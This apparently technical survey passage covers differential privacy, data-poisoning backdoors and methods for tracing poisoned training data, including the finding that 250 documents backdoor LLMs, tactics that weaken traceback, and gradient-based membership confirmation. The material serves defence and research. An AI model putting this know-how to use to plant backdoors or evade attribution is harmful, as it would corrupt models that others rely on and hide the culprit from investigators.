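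Ramesh and colleagues instead tested how often a fact has to appear before a model trained with DP learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented statements about the capitals of fictional places, in 15 passes over the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 the model did not learn even facts that appeared that often.

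VaultGemma recites frequent text despite having a much smaller epsilon. The two results are compatible because the amount of noise relative to the batch also matters, and Google's batches of half a million sequences let the common signal add up while much of the noise averages out. The number of copies a model needs therefore depends on the training run and can't be determined from epsilon alone. Ramesh and colleagues used only five facts at each frequency, so their thresholds are approximate even for GPT-2.

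### What an auditor could look for

Suppose again that VaultGemma recommends a dangerous dose, and that Google lets an auditor search the training data. If the wrong dose appears in only one sequence, that sequence made the fault at most 7.4 times as likely. It may have contributed, but its effect may not be measurable. Deleting it would probably not help, and the auditor has little reason to blame whoever wrote it.

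If 500 websites copied the wrong dose from one another, the guarantee places no useful limit on their combined effect on the model. Each copy might still get a low attribution score. The auditor would have to gather the near copies, score them as a group, and ideally retrain without all of them. A prejudice that thousands of authors express in different words would require the same steps, but that group is harder to assemble because a text search won't find it. An attacker who can plant many documents may also benefit from the lack of a useful limit on their combined effect.

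Retraining would be expensive. Training VaultGemma took 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, and because DP adds fresh noise to each run, an auditor might need more than one pair of runs to tell whether the group mattered. The auditor would probably have to experiment on smaller models first, and the number of copies needed may be different in those models.

No published study appears to have traced VaultGemma's behavior to its training data. Such studies are possible for fairly large models. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* describes searching a training corpus of more than 160 billion tokens for examples that influenced a model with 8 billion parameters. VaultGemma is smaller, but its training mixture is about 80 times larger than that corpus.

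A more basic obstacle is that outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Google released the model's weights and described its training method, but its model card identifies the data only as web documents, code and mathematics. DP is not the cause, since outside auditors of Gemma 2, which Google trained on the same mixture without DP, cannot inspect the data either. By contrast, anyone can search the training data of Ai2's OLMo models. Diwan and colleagues had to use the Pile as a substitute because they could not look up the real passages.

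Google could give auditors some of what they need without releasing the training data. For a model like VaultGemma, the most useful fact about a suspicious passage is whether it occurs in one training sequence or in thousands. A search service could report the number of sequences containing the passage, with noise added. Adding or removing one sequence changes this count by at most 1, so a small amount of noise would hide whether a passage occurs once or not at all, but an auditor could still easily tell either case from 500 occurrences. Google would have to limit each auditor's queries, because the privacy loss from each one, measured by epsilon, adds up.

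## Backdoors in models trained with differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) may make poisoned data harder to trace, but it could also prevent some backdoors from forming, because it limits how much each poisoned record can change the model. At common values of epsilon, the formal guarantee covers only a handful of poisoned records. In experiments, however, DP-SGD has stopped much larger attacks.

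### The limit for k poisoned records

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out what DP implies for an attacker who can add, delete or change *k* training records. They measure the attack by its cost, meaning how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, the cost could be the share of inputs with the trigger that the model still handles correctly. If $J(D)$ is the average cost over many training runs on clean data and $J(\tilde D)$ the average on poisoned data, then with δ = 0

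$$J(\tilde D) \;\ge\; e^{-k\varepsilon}\, J(D)$$

Group privacy limits how much an attacker can reduce the attack's cost function by poisoning a given number of records. When δ is zero, cutting the cost to a tenth takes at least 3 poisoned records at ε = 1 and 24 at ε = 0.1. The cost can reach exactly zero only if δ is above zero and the attacker poisons enough records.

The same reasoning limits how fast the attack's success rate can grow, to a factor of e^(kε). Suppose a model trained on clean data gives the attacker's chosen answer for 1 percent of inputs with the trigger. Taking the lower of the two limits and ignoring δ, the success rate after poisoning can be at most:

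| Poisoned records | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 1.6% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 250 | 12.2% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The limit depends only on the product of *k* and ε, and is useless once that product reaches about 5. Ma and colleagues also attacked two older private training methods for simple models. The attacks worked with enough poisoned records, but achieved less than the formula allows. They concluded that DP seems to protect better than the theory predicts, but left open why.

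### Attack success in experiments

*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) compared four methods on small image classifiers: DP-SGD, PATE, ALIBI and LP-2ST. PATE divides the private data among many "teacher" models and trains a final model on their noisy votes. ALIBI and LP-2ST protect only the labels of the training examples, which requires less noise.

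For CIFAR-10, the researchers started from a network pretrained on other images and trained only its final layers. All the poisoned images came from one class, and the strongest attack poisoned half of it, about 2,500 of the 50,000 training images. Without any protection, the classifier correctly labeled 91.2 percent of clean test images, and the backdoor worked on 98.1 percent of images with the trigger.

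Protection against this attack was incomplete. With LP-2ST at ε = 1, the backdoor still worked 39 percent of the time, and accuracy fell to 78 percent. DP-SGD, ALIBI and LP-2ST at ε = 1 almost completely stopped weaker attacks that poisoned at most a tenth of the class, while accuracy fell by about 10 percent.

Razmi and colleagues then looked for the largest epsilon at which an attack on a tenth of the class succeeded at most 1 percent of the time.

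| Method | Epsilon | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.7% |
| PATE | No guarantee (no noise) | 85.0% |
| ALIBI | 2 (labels only) | 89.5% |
| LP-2ST | 0.9 (labels only) | 79.9% |

DP-SGD stopped a backdoor attack that used about 500 poisoned images, while reducing accuracy by less than 3 points. The group epsilon for 500 records is 1,000, so the privacy guarantee did not rule out a completely successful attack. Protection also exceeded the guarantee in Noor and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, where DP models revealed none of the secrets that appeared 50 times.

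PATE shows especially clearly that protection against backdoors need not come from differential privacy. It worked best without noise, which leaves it with no privacy guarantee. With 200 teachers, each is trained on few poisoned images, and PATE can discard any image on which too few teachers agree.

DP-SGD's results also changed with the optimizer, learning rate and clipping threshold. Razmi and colleagues suspect that a model trained with a low learning rate, heavy noise and tight clipping may hardly learn normal images yet still learn the trigger, because the trigger is striking and always looks the same. DP training could then weaken the model and leave the backdoor in place. The experiments used only one simple kind of trigger on two small datasets, so the percentages are weak evidence about language models.

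### Noise or clipping

Researchers had already disagreed about why DP-SGD resists poisoning. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that poisoned examples tend to have larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. DP-SGD shrinks large gradients and adds noise that obscures their direction. It helped even at settings that gave no meaningful privacy, for example by halving the damage from randomly flipped labels. It did little against one strong attack, which Hong and colleagues consider unrealistic.

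Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argued that DP itself does not defend against poisoning and that gradient clipping probably explains the earlier successes. To separate the effect of DP from that of clipping, they tested a private method for simple classifiers that adds noise to the training objective instead of clipping gradients. Each attack used five poisoned records to change the model's answer on one test case. They scored the resulting loss on a scale where 0 is the loss of an ordinary model trained on clean data and 1 is the loss of an ordinary model after the attack.

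On handwritten digits, stronger privacy made the result worse. The private models' median score rose from 9.2 at ε = 2 to 16.5 at ε = 1 and 27.3 at ε = 0.5. Clipping without noise did better than ordinary training in 45 to 60 percent of cases at three of the four thresholds tested.

However, this scale counts errors caused by both the noise and the attack. A private model might score 27 because it handles that test case badly even when trained on clean data. Ma and colleagues had compared poisoned private models with clean private models, which isolates the attack's effect. A developer deciding whether to use DP should care about the total error. An investigator needs to know which errors the attack caused, because errors caused by the noise can't be traced to any training examples.

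The clearest evidence that clipping weakens backdoors comes from Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*. They poisoned 1 percent of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and the backdoor worked 97 percent of the time on an ordinary model. Clipping alone cut the success rate to 0.35 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 99.0 to 97.8 percent. Adding a little noise made no clear difference.

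Razmi and colleagues kept the clipping threshold fixed and found that more noise generally lowered both the attack's success and the model's accuracy. But a developer mainly concerned about poisoning could first try clipping without noise. This might stop simple backdoors without the random changes that make training runs harder to compare, though it would give the people in the data no privacy guarantee.

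### Certificates against backdoors

A certificate proves that no attack within stated limits, including one that experiments have not tried, would change a given prediction. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives certificates from the privacy analysis of DP-SGD and tests them on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

These certificates apply to a vote among many models. The defender trains each model using DP-SGD with fresh random choices, then runs them all on the same test image. Suppose 99 percent classify it as "truck". The privacy analysis limits how far an attacker could lower that share by adding or removing *R* training images. If "truck" would still win in the worst case, the defender can certify that adding or removing *R* images wouldn't change the prediction.

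The paper plots certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certificate, against *R*. Its training settings also allow a rough estimate of how large *R* can be. The CIFAR-10 models were trained with noise of σ = 3, batches of 128 images and eight passes through the data. By the paper's approximation, these settings limit one image's influence to a μ of at most about 0.048 on the bell-curve scale used earlier, and the influence of *R* images to at most *R* times that.

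A 99 percent majority would therefore hold with up to about 48 poisoned images, and a 90 percent majority with up to about 26. The corresponding epsilon is only about 0.15 at δ = 0.00001. For the 99 percent majority, the simple group formula would certify about 25 images, roughly half as many as the more detailed analysis. Certifying 250 images would take about five times as much noise, or a much larger dataset.

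The paper also corrects an earlier certificate for DP-SGD. That certificate assumed that a group of poisoned records could move the sum of gradients no further than one record could, but *r* records can move it up to *r* times as far.

A backdoor attack also changes the test image. The defender therefore adds noise to the image before each vote, which extends the certificate to small changes in it. In one experiment with handwritten digits, the certificate covered changes of up to 0.2, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1, so a visible trigger would fall outside this certificate.

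The certificate for training data alone has no such limit, because it applies to any image the system receives. It guarantees that the vote gives the same answer as it would have with clean training data, although a trigger might confuse models trained on clean data too. A company that trains and deploys a single model cannot use these certificates, and training many large language models for a vote would be very expensive.

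### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

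One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also largely determined whether the attack worked, even when clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

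Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. Backdoors that trigger more complex behaviors may need more poisoned documents. These models were trained without DP, so 250 poisoned documents is not a threshold for models trained with it.

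A DP guarantee for single records gives almost no protection against an attack of this size. If each document counts as one record, keeping the success rate below 10 percent in the earlier example would require an epsilon of about 0.009, whereas VaultGemma's is 2. VaultGemma's records are 1,024-token sequences, and the poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, so 250 documents would fill at least 410 records. Even under the more favorable bell-curve estimate, 11 sequences could raise a 1 percent chance of success to about 90 percent.

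A guarantee for each contributor would not help much with text from the open web, because an attacker could spread the documents over many sites.

A rough calculation suggests that the noise alone might not stop the attack on VaultGemma. Training would use the 410 sequences about 1,640 times in total. If each use contributed a gradient of the full clipped length *C*, all in the same direction, the gradients would add up to 1,640*C*. The noise in that direction over 100,000 steps would typically add up to about 193*C*. Real gradients change direction and shrink as the model learns, so the actual effect would be smaller, and only a training experiment could show whether the attack would work.

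### Traceback when a backdoor survives

None of these studies appears to have tested traceback on a backdoor that survived DP training. Du and colleagues came closest. They ranked the training images by loss, expecting the model to fit the poisoned ones worst. They scored each ranking by its precision averaged over all cutoffs. A random ranking would score about the same as the percentage of images that are poisoned, for example 1 or 5 percent.

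| Training method | Score, 1% poisoned | Score, 5% poisoned | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27% | 15% | 97–98% |
| Clipping only | 92% | 95% | 0.3–0.4% |
| Clipping and a little noise | 94–95% | 93–95% | 0.3–0.4% |

Clipping made the poisoned images much easier to find, but only because the backdoor had failed. The clipped models never learned the false labels, so their loss on those images stayed high. The ordinary models did learn them, and many poisoned images didn't stand out as a result. Du and colleagues therefore showed that training with clipping can expose an attempted attack. If a backdoor survives DP training, the model presumably fits the poisoned images as the ordinary models did, and ranking images by loss should lose much of its advantage.

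Too much noise can make detection worse. In a related test, Du and colleagues looked for pictures of letters among handwritten digits. When 0.1 percent of the images were letters, the detection score was 100 percent with moderate noise but 66 percent with the most noise, because that model had not learned the digits properly.

In theory, a DP guarantee could help an investigator by putting a lower limit on the number of records an attacker poisoned. Suppose a backdoor works on 90 percent of inputs with the trigger, when 1 percent would be expected after training on clean data. If these rates are averages over training runs, the attacker must have used at least 45 records at ε = 0.1, or 5 at ε = 1, so the investigator should look for a group of records. At ε = 8, one record could be enough. A single model gives weaker evidence than an average, since it may have come from an unusual run.

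Privacy auditors can use the same relationship to test a claimed epsilon. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) used poisoning attacks to measure how private DP-SGD is in practice.

DP training could also make it harder to trace a backdoor to the records that caused it. Because clipping limits each record's influence, a surviving backdoor may depend on many records that each get a low score. Adding up scores by contributor should help, because records that train the model on the same trigger are likely to push it in similar directions. Fu and colleagues found that only about half of the top-ranked images matched, but that doesn't settle this, since they studied ordinary images rather than a group planted for one purpose.

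Retraining would remain the best check. If a backdoor works 98 percent of the time and disappears when the investigator retrains the model without one contributor's records, a few runs may be enough to confirm the cause. Confirming the cause may take more runs if the backdoor works only 39 percent of the time.

A direct test would need an ordinary model and a DP model with equally successful backdoors, because a weak backdoor could otherwise look like a failure of traceback. Researchers could run the same traceback method on both models and compare how many poisoned records it finds and how many innocent contributors it flags. Razmi and colleagues' strongest attack would be a convenient starting point, since it sometimes still worked after training with a privacy guarantee.

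Such a test would require the investigator to have access to the training records. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues point out that privacy measures can also conceal attackers while a system is still collecting data. Some systems train on users' devices and encrypt each user's update so that the server can read only the combined result. The server then cannot screen individual updates for even obvious signs of poisoning.

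## Tracing poisoned data that nobody is allowed to see

Suppose ten hospitals train a shared model to read X-rays, using secure multi-party computation (MPC) so that nobody outside a hospital sees its images. Months later the model labels a scan with obvious pneumonia as healthy, and a doctor notices a small mark in the corner. One or more hospitals probably supplied poisoned images. An investigator cannot open anyone's images, and some hospitals may have deleted theirs.

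Researchers have built systems for cases where the training data can't be inspected, which trace a bad output to contributors instead of individual records. In tests, the systems identified the sources of a crude backdoor almost every time but often missed the sources of subtler attacks.

### Clearing the innocent by unlearning

The first traceback tool for poisoned neural networks, presented by Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues in *Poison Forensics* (2021), assumed full access to the training data. They had tried influence functions on a simple backdoor in CIFAR-10, but precision and recall both stayed below 69 percent. On the much larger ImageNet, the calculation was still running after 15 days on four GPUs. They attribute the poor accuracy to the group effect of poisoning, so their tool looks for groups of training examples.

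The tool starts by treating every training example as possibly poisoned. It sorts the examples into clusters according to how they affect the model's parameters. It then approximately unlearns one cluster, by adjusting the model until it no longer gives confident answers on those examples, and runs the bad input again. If the wrong answer is as strong as before, the tool treats the cluster as clean and drops it. It repeats this process on the remaining examples until it can rule out no more of them.

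This needs only a yes or no for each cluster, which is much easier to get than an accurate score for each example. Shan and colleagues report that, across six attacks on image and malware classifiers, over 98.4 percent of the examples the tool flagged were poisoned, and it flagged 96.8 percent of the poisoned examples.

Every step uses the training data. MPC servers could in principle run the same steps on secret-shared data, but they would lose the benefit of pruning. Normally each round takes less computation than the last because fewer suspect examples remain. If MPC servers skipped the cleared examples, they would reveal which ones had been cleared. Rose and colleagues explain that each round therefore has to process the whole training set.

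Camel, a system from *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* (2022), treats each contributor's dataset as one unit instead of using clusters. It prepares one copy of the model per contributor in advance, with that contributor's data approximately unlearned. When someone reports a bad output, Camel runs the input through every copy. If only the copy with hospital C's data unlearned gets the answer right, hospital C is the suspect.

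Tracing becomes harder when several hospitals supplied poison, because a copy of the model trained without C's images still learns the backdoor from D's. Rose and colleagues prove that exact retraining can fail completely in this case. If a model can fit the clean and the poisoned data equally well, removing one of two identical poisoned datasets does not change the set of best models.

Approximate unlearning does better than exact retraining in this case because it also pushes the model away from confident answers on similar images. For a trigger that never appears in clean data, Rose and colleagues derive an idealized formula for the result:

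$$p' = p + s\left(\frac{1}{C} - p\right)$$

Here *p* is the model's original probability for the attacker's answer, *p′* is the probability after unlearning a contributor's data, *s* is that contributor's share of the poison, and *C* is the number of classes. With ten classes and *p* at 99.9 percent, unlearning a sole culprit's data lowers the probability to 10 percent. Unlearning the data of one of four equal culprits lowers it only to 77 percent, but this is still a clear signal because, under this formula, unlearning an innocent contributor's data leaves the probability unchanged.

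An attacker can weaken the signal by giving many of the poisoned images random labels, so that the model only slightly prefers the wrong answer. If *p* is 20 percent, unlearning one of four culprits lowers it to 17.5 percent, a drop that is easy to mistake for chance. Rose and colleagues combined random labels with a backdoor that shifts every class to a different one. This ties the attack's success to the model's normal accuracy, so unlearning innocent data also disrupts the attack. Against a single malicious contributor, the unlearning method then scored 0.32 on a ranking measure where 1 means the culprit always comes first, compared with an average of 0.29 for a random order of ten contributors.

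### Comparing gradients

UTrace, Rose and colleagues' own system, unlearns nothing. It compares the gradient of the bad output with gradients it stored during training:

1. Save the model at evenly spaced checkpoints during training. For CIFAR-10 there were 50.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of every training example for the network's final layer only. This takes little more work than running the example through the network once.
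3. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix that compresses it to 64 numbers, and store the result. The contributors can now delete their data.
4. When someone reports a bad output, compute its gradient at the same checkpoints, with the wrong answer as the target, and compress it with the same matrices.
5. Measure the cosine similarity between this gradient and each stored one, multiply by the step size, and add up the results over the checkpoints. This gives every training example a score.
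6. Average the *k* highest scores in each contributor's dataset, with *k* = 32 for CIFAR-10, and rank the contributors by that average.

As a formula, the score of contributor *i* for a bad output $\hat z$ is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k(D_i)}\;\sum_{t}\eta_t\,\cos\big(g_t(z),\,g_t(\hat z)\big)$$

where $D_i$ is the contributor's dataset, $g_t$ a compressed gradient at checkpoint *t*, and $\eta_t$ the step size.

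The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. TracIn's score also grows with the gradients' lengths. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found that this dependence on length makes older attribution methods overlook examples the model has learned well, because examples with low loss tend to have short gradients. The overlooked examples usually include those behind a successful backdoor.

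Suppose the bad output's gradient is (3, 4). A poisoned image that the model has learned well has the gradient (0.3, 0.4), and a confusing but clean image has (4, −2). TracIn's dot product is 2.5 for the poisoned image and 4 for the clean one, so the clean image ranks higher. Cosine similarity reverses the ranking, with 1 for the poisoned image and 0.18 for the clean one.

Hammoudeh and Lowd mixed 150 handwritten zeros into 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, and gave the zeros the same label as the airplanes. When the model classified a new zero, older methods consistently failed to rank the training zeros as influential. Removing the effect of gradient length improved the ranking by a factor of up to 25.

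Compression adds some error. When gradients are compressed to 64 numbers, two unrelated ones typically appear to have a cosine of about 0.1 or -0.1 instead of 0. UTrace draws a new random matrix at each checkpoint, so these errors largely cancel out over 50 checkpoints.

A small example shows why UTrace averages only the top scores. Three contributors, A, B and C, have five images each, and *k* is 2. B's two highest-scoring images are poisoned. C is innocent but has many ordinary images of the class the model wrongly chose.

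| Contributor | Scores of its images | Average of all five | Average of top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02, −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.90, 0.85, −0.10, −0.12, −0.15 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.35, 0.30, 0.28, 0.27, 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

An average over all images would put C first. The average of the top two puts B first by a wide margin.

Now suppose the attacker also controls A and swaps B's 0.85 image for A's −0.03 image. The top-two averages become 0.48 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.33 for C. The order is still right, but the gap is much smaller. An investigator who accuses only contributors above 0.5 would have accused B before the swap but nobody after it.

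### How often the tracing worked

Rose and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among ten contributors, about 5,000 images each, and made one to four of the contributors malicious. They used models trained on clean data to set the threshold for an accusation, so that errors not caused by poisoning would rarely lead to an accusation.

The standard backdoor used 2,500 images with a visible trigger and a wrong label. The subpopulation attack used 1,000 mislabeled images resembling a small group of targets. The other two were clean-label attacks, which altered 500 images slightly and kept their correct labels. Witches' Brew makes the model misclassify one chosen image, and Sleeper Agent plants a backdoor. The table gives the percentage of malicious contributors that each method flagged.

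| Attack | UTrace, one malicious | UTrace, four malicious | Unlearning, one malicious | Unlearning, four malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard backdoor | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

On the standard backdoor, unlearning identified every malicious contributor but also flagged up to 2.5 percent of innocent ones, compared with at most 0.02 percent for UTrace. With nine innocent contributors, a 2.5 percent rate means about one false flag in every four or five traces, while UTrace's rate means one in several hundred. The standard backdoor was also an easy case, because a single malicious contributor had poisoned half of its images.

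Against Sleeper Agent, unlearning did better than UTrace at every number of culprits tested. An investigator able to run both methods would have reason to do so, since each caught attacks that the other mostly missed. The random-label attack that defeated unlearning hardly affected UTrace, which still identified more than 95 percent of the culprits. In a test on film reviews, UTrace detected 81 percent of the contributors behind one backdoor, while unlearning detected 5 percent.

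When four contributors shared the Witches' Brew images, no score reached UTrace's threshold for flagging someone, but a malicious contributor still ranked first in every trial. That ranking would help an investigator decide whom to question first. It would not justify an accusation, because someone ranks first even when the model made an ordinary mistake and nobody poisoned the data.

The results also depend on *k*. With four malicious contributors, detection of the standard backdoor fell from nearly 100 percent at *k* = 32 to under 40 percent at *k* = 64, while the subpopulation attack was easiest to detect at *k* = 256. Rose and colleagues explain that a large *k* lets clean images dilute the score, but that doesn't obviously account for the drop at 64, since each malicious contributor had about 625 poisoned images. In a real case, the investigator would have to choose *k* without knowing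 which attack was used.

### What the secrecy costs

UTrace's preparation for CIFAR-10 took 374 hours in MPC, compared with 696 for Camel. These figures assume that the servers follow the protocol, though they may try to learn private data from what they receive. Protecting against servers that deviate from it raised the times to 1,372 hours for UTrace and 2,734 for Camel, or about two and four months.

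Camel takes so long because it prepares a separate copy of the model for each contributor. With ten contributors and five passes through the data per copy, it needed 50 passes, while training itself took only 30. With 1,000 contributors, it would need 5,000. UTrace's preparation time depends on the number of training examples and checkpoints, so splitting the same data among more contributors adds little time.

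After the preparation, a UTrace trace took 44 to 48 seconds on a local network without protection against cheating servers. With that protection it took about three and a half minutes, while Camel needed 27 seconds because it only runs the bad input through ten models. The distance between servers affects the time much more than the choice of method does, because MPC servers exchange a long series of messages. With a delay of 80 milliseconds per round trip, the fastest UTrace trace took an hour and three quarters.

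The hospitals have to do the preparation before anyone knows whether an attack happened, even if nobody ever poisons the model. It took more than two weeks for a network with about 11 million parameters and 50,000 tiny images, and would take much longer for a large language model.

Investigators also cannot inspect the evidence to check that it is genuine. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) warn in *Holding Secrets Accountable* that a party asked to supply its data again for an audit could alter it first. UTrace avoids that problem by storing the gradients during training, but someone could report an invented "bad output" to frame a contributor. Rose and colleagues assume that nobody does so, and suggest adding Lycklama and colleagues' cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that bind their maker to a value without revealing it.

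Even with genuine evidence, the investigator learns only which contributor ranks highest. The ranking cannot distinguish a deliberate attack from a labeling error, or a dishonest hospital from one whose files an intruder altered. The hospital could inspect its images if it still has them. Retraining without the suspect's data would test the accusation, though Rose and colleagues' theorem suggests leaving out all the suspects together. But retraining requires another full run in MPC, and it is impossible if the other hospitals have deleted their data.

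### Tracing from clients' updates

Federated learning keeps data private by leaving it with each client, such as a hospital or a phone. The client trains the current model on its data and sends the server only the resulting change in the parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new model, and the process repeats.

FLForensics, from Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, stores the shared model and the clients' updates at certain rounds. When someone finds a bad output, the server scores each client by how far its updates pushed the model toward that output:

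$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\,\nabla \ell(\hat z;\, w_t)\cdot u_t^{(i)}$$

Here $w_t$ is the shared model in round *t*, $u_t^{(i)}$ is client *i*'s update, and $\alpha_t$ is the step size. The formula resembles TracIn but uses a client's whole update in place of a training example's gradient.

A client can have a high score without being malicious. For example, a hospital that treats mostly pneumonia pushes the model toward answering "pneumonia" on every image, including one with an attacker's trigger. Jia and colleagues therefore compute a second score, using a random input with the same answer. The pneumonia hospital scores high on both, while a malicious client scores high only on the first. Clients with few examples of that answer score low on both. The server then clusters the clients by their two scores and flags as malicious those whose second score is low relative to the first.

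UTrace may have more trouble with such specialized hospitals. Rose and colleagues gave their contributors almost the same mix of classes, so we can infer little from their false-positive rates about a group in which one hospital treats children and another treats cancer. Jia and colleagues found that both Poison Forensics and the cosine score of Hammoudeh and Lowd, which UTrace builds on, did worse when the training data was unbalanced.

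FLForensics needs to read each client's updates to score that client. Many federated systems prevent this with secure aggregation, which encrypts the updates so that the server sees only their sum.

One way to trace poisoned data is to estimate a client's update from sums of several clients' updates. *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) does this for a related problem, in which a publisher hides a watermark in its documents and wants to know which clients trained on them without permission. In each round, the server requests the summed updates of several random groups that include the client and several that don't. It subtracts the average sum of the groups without the client from the average sum of the groups with it, which gives a noisy estimate of the client's update. The publisher tests whether adding that estimate to the current model strengthens the watermark, and combines the results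 over several rounds.

FedAttr identified every offending client within five rounds, with no false positives, and added 6.3 percent to the training time. But all the clients in these tests followed the protocol, whereas a poisoner might manipulate its updates to avoid detection.

FedAttr also weakens the secrecy it works around. If the server had the sums of two groups that differed by only one hospital, it could subtract one from the other to get that hospital's exact update. FedAttr therefore rejects groups that are too similar. Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a single estimate reveals, and this limit gets stricter as the groups get larger.

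That limit applies only to the estimate, but the server also sees the separate sums used to compute it. Suppose three clients' updates are single numbers, and the server learns that A + B = 5, B + C = 7 and A + C = 6. It can then work out that A is 2, B is 3 and C is 4. In general, the server can recover every update if it has as many independent sums as there are clients. FedAttr requests at least two sums per client per round, so a curious server would usually have enough.

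Releasing only two scores per client, and no updates, would be safer. MPC servers can compute the FLForensics score from secret shares of the updates because it is a dot product of two vectors. This would bring FLForensics close to UTrace's design, with some of UTrace's overhead.

### What stored gradients give away

Replacing the data with stored gradients is only a gain in privacy if the gradients reveal less than the data did.

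Uncompressed gradients can reveal almost all of the data used to compute them. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images and text from the gradients of small batches. They started with random noise and adjusted it until its gradient matched the real one. The result closely resembled the original data.

They used gradients from the whole network, while UTrace uses only the final layer. But a single example's final-layer gradient also reveals a lot. Its part for class *c* is

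$$\nabla_{W_c}\ell = (p_c - y_c)\,f, \qquad \nabla_{b_c}\ell = p_c - y_c$$

where *f* is the list of features that the network extracted from the image, $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class *c*, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The difference $p_c - y_c$ is negative only for the correct class, so its sign gives away the label. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the features exactly. The features are not the image, but they can include much of what makes a scan medically interesting.

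Compression to 64 numbers prevents this simple division. But over 50 checkpoints, UTrace stores 3,200 numbers for each image, more than the 3,072 color values in the CIFAR-10 image they replace. So the small size of each compressed gradient doesn't guarantee privacy. The comparison doesn't prove that anyone could reconstruct the images, because many of the numbers carry overlapping information and gradients become tiny once the model has learned an image.

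Confirming a guess about the training data is much easier than reconstructing the data. The stored record includes the checkpoints and the random matrices, so anyone who can read it and already has a copy of a patient's scan can compute the scan's compressed gradients and look for a match. A match across 3,200 numbers would be near-certain proof that the scan was in the training data. The same method can fill in a missing detail. Someone who has the scan but not the diagnosis can try every possible diagnosis and see which one matches.

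UTrace's main protection is that nobody can normally read the record. The operators, whom Rose and colleagues call the model owners, hold the record only as secret shares, so an attacker would have to compromise enough owners to combine the shares. Contributors therefore face a risk that lasts as long as the model owners keep the shares, instead of one that ends with deletion, and the law may still treat the gradients as personal data.

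The rankings UTrace releases could also leak a little private information. Someone might submit a patient's scan as a "bad output" to see which hospital ranks first. Averaging the top 32 scores makes this harder, because one matching scan contributes only a small part of its hospital's score. Releasing individual scores would make the attack much easier, which is one reason Rose and colleagues keep them secret.

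A more private version of UTrace could store one combined gradient per hospital at each checkpoint instead of one per image. Rose and colleagues define a score of this kind but prefer to average the top scores, because poison that makes up only a small part of a dataset, such as 0.1 percent, barely changes a total. DP noise could protect the total, as it can protect average scores per vendor, but the investigator would probably miss five poisoned scans among 5,000.

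## What deletion requests and unlearning do to explanations and evidence

UTrace lets hospitals delete their images because it stores gradients first. Most organizations that receive a deletion request have not stored gradients. If they also remove the data's influence from a trained model, the model changes, so explanations of its earlier decisions may stop being true and evidence about its earlier behavior may disappear.

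### Advice that stops working

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the bank tells the applicant that earning $500 more a month would get the loan approved. Researchers call such advice algorithmic recourse. The usual methods look for the smallest change to a person's details that would lift the model's score over the approval threshold. The applicant may spend a year acting on the advice. If the bank retrains the model in the meantime because other customers withdrew their data, the extra $500 may no longer be enough.

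In *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022) looked for the few training records whose deletion would invalidate the most advice. In their main tests, models predicted first-year grades in a dataset of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, and repayment in a dataset of people with home-equity credit. Anyone with a score below the median counted as needing recourse. The researchers trained a linear regression and a model that approximates a very wide neural network, and generated advice with several standard methods.

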